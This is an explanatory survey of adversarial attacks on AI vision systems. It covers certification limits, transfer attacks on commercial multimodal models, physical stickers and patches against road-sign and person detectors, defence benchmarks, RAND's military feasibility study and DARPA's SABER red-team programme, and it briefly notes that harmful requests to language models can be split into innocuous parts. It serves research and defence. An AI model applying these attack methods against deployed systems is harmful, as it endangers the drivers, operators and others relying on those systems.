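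More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The noise needed for those radii reduced clean accuracy to 67%, 57% and 44%. The ImageNet budget in the table above, 4/255 on every value, allows changes with an L2 length of up to 6.1, about twice the largest of these radii.

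The defender also has to estimate p₁ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius with noise of 0.5 would be only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that certificates, as researchers present them, may provide more "security theater" than security. One of the paper's four authors works at DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm. Their main objection is that a certificate applies to whatever answer the model gives, even a wrong one. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can get one too, if the attacker pushes it far enough into the wrong class. A user therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether someone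 has already altered the picture.

Certificates may also help an attacker, because they give a minimum distance to the nearest input that the model would label differently, and the attacker can skip searching any closer than that. Cullen and colleagues recommended showing certificates only to trusted users, and added that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image.

A certificate can still show that an attack did not change the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the attacker has altered a picture by less than the altered picture's certified radius, the original lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. This holds only if the attacker stays within the limit, which researchers can enforce in an experiment but a defender cannot enforce on an opponent.

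### Whether anyone could score 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 robustness remains unsolved simply because researchers have not trained large enough models. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For pictures of perfect quality, the formula was

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

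N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, and the formulas predict that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times what their record model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time.

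They then looked for the cause of the plateau. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people labelled the altered versions of those pictures and got about 64% right. Assuming people would also have recognised every picture the model got right, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Using GPT-4 as a fourth judge, Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people chose the same class instead of the original one, so an altered horse might now look like something else. Such a picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because its true class has changed.

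The evidence that some pictures are invalid is fairly good, but the exact limit is uncertain. All three people were on the research team, and the formula extrapolates so far that the agreement with it could be partly luck. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels on a side, so the share of invalid pictures may differ at higher resolutions.

The benchmark's invalid pictures explain only part of the model's shortfall. Without them, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. Bartoldson and colleagues call the problem "still unsolved" and think closing the gap will take better algorithms, because scaling alone would be impractical.

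### Large models and the dispute over progress

Larger models trained on ordinary data also gain some robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. On the data trend alone, moving from the smallest training set to the largest would cut the rate from about 36% to 23%. The attacks used visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and artistic styles, chosen without knowledge of the model, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to small changes calculated from a model's gradient.

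Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, are a better test of whether scale has solved the original problem. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reported that slightly altered pictures still misled six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and relied on the attack transferring to the commercial ones, a technique about ten years old. Success varied widely between models and tasks, and pictures with prominent text were harder to use. An attentive viewer could notice some of the changes. Because the researchers chose the pictures by hand, their success rates do not apply to pictures in general. The results still show that years of growth in models and data have not removed the weakness.

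In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called even robustness to small changes "largely unsolved" and argued that language models pose a harder problem. Researchers can test a picture classifier by specifying how much an attacker may change the picture and counting the wrong labels, but an attacker can write anything to a language model, and people may disagree about whether its reply is harmful. Text also comes in separate units that an attacker cannot adjust slightly, so gradients are less useful and the strongest attacks often come from people. This makes it difficult to automate the worst-case search that adversarial training depends on.

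Rando and colleagues also described opposing views. One is that the field only appears to have stalled because it has moved from a toy problem to real security. They agreed that real attacks deserve study, but replied that researchers who cannot solve a precisely defined problem are unlikely to solve a vague one. Another view is that language models are easier to protect in one respect. An image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, whereas a language model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.

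Some researchers think that layers of filters and some secrecy will make failures rare enough. Others point out that new models are harder to attack than old ones. Rando and colleagues conceded that such measures protect ordinary users and that average resistance may be improving, but they saw little improvement against the worst attacks. They also warned that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a defence.

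How much this matters depends on how often an attacker can try. The researchers behind the May 2026 attacks noted that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could test variants privately until one worked. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen tries.

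## Attacks on physical objects, and what is known about military systems

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. Someone trying to fool a drone or a car usually cannot access the file and has to change what the camera sees instead, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. The change has to keep working as the camera moves.

### What a physical attack has to survive

A printed pattern loses detail before it reaches the classifier. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras miss very faint differences. The pattern also shrinks with distance, skews with the viewing angle and changes with the light. The attacker cannot control the background, whereas most attacks on image files alter it along with the object.

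Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of an attack's effect survives printing and photography. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the cropped photographs through the classifier they had designed the attacks for. They did nothing to make the changes more robust to this process. Each row of the table covers about a hundred randomly chosen pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

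| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Accuracy on photographs of unaltered pictures | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

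The attack that worked best on digital images was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues thought this was because attacks with many steps rely on finely tuned changes, which printing and photographing destroy. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment with attacks that accounted for the printer and camera. These attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, although the test used only six pictures.

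*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes solid objects that fool an image classifier from most directions. The researchers designed a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle using expectation over transformation, a method that optimises the pattern's average effect across simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They chose the target label, "rifle", at random. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso 59 times and as a baseball 10 times. It correctly labelled prints of both objects without the adversarial patterns. A pattern generally has to change an object's appearance more to work under a wider range of conditions.

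In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put clearly visible black and white stickers, designed to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. They tested the attack on a road-sign classifier they had built themselves, which was 91% accurate on ordinary test signs. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every stationary test, at various distances and angles, and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

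The attackers who achieved these success rates knew everything about the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues' classifier also received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign using an object detector, a model that locates and labels things in a larger scene.

### Why a patch escapes the budget

Stickers like these are adversarial patches, which cover part of a scene and can use any colours the attacker can print. A patch can change a pixel value across its whole range, about 32 times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows, while the rest of the picture stays the same. Neither adversarial training with the usual budget nor randomized smoothing covers this kind of change.

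Researchers who study adversarial patches limit the area the attacker may cover. They often design one pattern to work in many scenes, since an attacker rarely knows exactly what the camera will see.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including Eykholt and colleagues', and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. They drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and ran each test three times.

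Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

This is good evidence that published success rates overstate the danger to a car picked at random, but a particular car may still be vulnerable. One of the two successful attacks was Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. An attacker who could buy or borrow the same car could find out in advance which sticker works.

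Wang and colleagues suggested that memory is part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, the system stored a sign after detecting it for a single second. It kept the sign in memory even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only once the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there. With only a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, the false sign would register 65% of the time.

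When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks with memory included, some fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the model. But memory cannot explain all of their road results, because the only car without memory resisted all six attacks, while the car that missed the stop sign had memory.

### Defences against patches

Most patch defences look for the patch and remove or blur it before the detector processes the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences for detectors that find people in images. They used 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images, compared with 1,011 images in Apricot, an earlier collection of photographed patches. They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed people and false detections.

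Without a defence, the average score under attack was 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 76.5, and its worst result was 55.8. Another defence, PAD, averaged 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

Unlike those attacks, adaptive attacks are designed to get around the defences. Zheng and colleagues ran these too and concluded that they "can substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD held up well. They attributed PAD's success to a complex component that makes the gradient hard to use, and another defence's relative resistance to its randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that these properties often stop only the particular attack being used, so a better adaptive attack might well break both defences.

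Two of the eleven defences had mathematical guarantees, but only for patches limited in number and size. In a test with a single patch they scored about 70, compared with about 87 for NutNet. The computing time for one of the two defences grows exponentially with the number of patches.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches. Without a defence, detection improved from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres. PAD performed worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

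### RAND's drone and Jeep

Distance matters even more for aircraft. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, argued that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They imagined an army using AI to find a valuable enemy asset in camera images, radar images and intercepted radio messages.

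For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors. Patches inserted digitally cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones worked only from low altitude. At 100 feet, the printed patches made detectors mistake the Jeep for two separate objects. Much above that, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The team concluded that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

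The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The patch stopped working because the Jeep looked too small in the image. A surveillance camera with a long lens would show the vehicle, and presumably the patch, in more detail from the same height. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often classified the Jeep as a building.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

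They also argue that an enemy has simpler options. They tested software that identifies speakers from Mandarin recordings. A well-known adversarial attack reduced its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. People also cannot hear the change in sampling rate, so the altered recording is itself an adversarial example, and making it requires no knowledge of the model. The result shows that attackers may not need sophisticated methods, so it gives little reason to trust the software.

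### Safeguards around the model

Zhang and colleagues argued for military AI without relying on robust models. They accepted that a determined enemy will always find a way in, but thought that several sensors, secrecy, human review and fast retraining could make attacks require a lot of resources. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly argues that organisations in general can manage the risk through the design of the wider system.

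A printed patch does nothing to a radar image or a radio intercept, so combining sensors probably offers the best protection against patches. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a combined system, though, and the protection depends largely on how the system handles conflicting detections. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, an attacker has to hide from every sensor, but false alarms become more common. Three sensors that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time would together do so about 3% of the time. If two of the three sensors have to agree, an attacker needs to defeat only two.

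Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues described the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but two of the three failed to identify her correctly. The software also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Small drones may carry too few kinds of sensor for this safeguard to help much.

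The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a model secret protects it from attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was normally 73% accurate. They reduced its accuracy to 8% with full knowledge of the model, and to 18% without knowing its design or training data. They warned that the model was simple and that their substitute data may have been unusually similar to the original training data. Most attacks failed to transfer in the tests on commercial cars, which suggests that secrecy helps more in practice.

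Secrecy protects a model only until someone steals it or captures a machine that runs it. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models for that event. But splitting the training data among three models weakened each one, and accuracy under the same uninformed attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%.

**Retraining.** In a simulated radar test, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32. After retraining on images with reflectors, it scored 56, but the test did not include an enemy who then tried a different attack. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch defences and tested them on kinds of patch left out of the training. Against one of these kinds, the score of one defence, SAC, rose from 4 to 71, while another's rose only from 18 to 22.

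Retraining also can't start until someone notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks and that installing it could take hours, but said the time needed to detect the attack was "highly variable" and depended partly on luck.

In RAND's scenario, human reviewers check the objects that the AI reports. They can catch false alarms, but if an attack hides an object from the AI, there is no report to check. Reviewing all the material would help, but the scenario assumes there is far too much of it. An enemy could also overwhelm the reviewers with decoys, a tactic that RAND left for later work.

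An attacker may break into the network instead of trying to fool the camera. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the network. Cyber defence would not stop an attack that uses a sticker on a real object, but the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

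### SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded research on defences under an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about attacks. On the programme's page, *SABER*, DARPA states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that the attacks would fail in combat, or that nobody has properly tested the systems.

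SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a 24-month plan with two nine-month exercises. One targets a self-driving ground vehicle, whose sensors may include cameras, thermal imaging, lidar and radar, and the other targets a drone with ordinary cameras and perhaps thermal ones. The red team may combine physical objects with cyberattacks and electronic warfare, and will try to slow the vehicle down and make the drone fail its missions. Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data and communications around it.

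The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 miles an hour to 10, P is 0.5. The goal is for R to be 40% higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first. But R also rises if the team produces attacks more cheaply or quickly while the vehicle performs as before, so a higher R does not by itself show how vulnerable the vehicle is.

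The exercises could still answer several of the open questions. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will face multiple sensors and work with different levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none. That would test secrecy and sensor fusion on real military machines. Making the systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, but the red team will pass on what it learns.

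DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. It announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems only that February, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware, a software company, is leading work on physical attacks under another contract. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so the public may never see the most important findings.

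The US military is already adopting AI systems. In January 2026, DARPA said that its off-road driving software, RACER, was ready to move to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Bresnick and Probasco wrote in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the US military uses an AI system called Maven for work that includes targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran.
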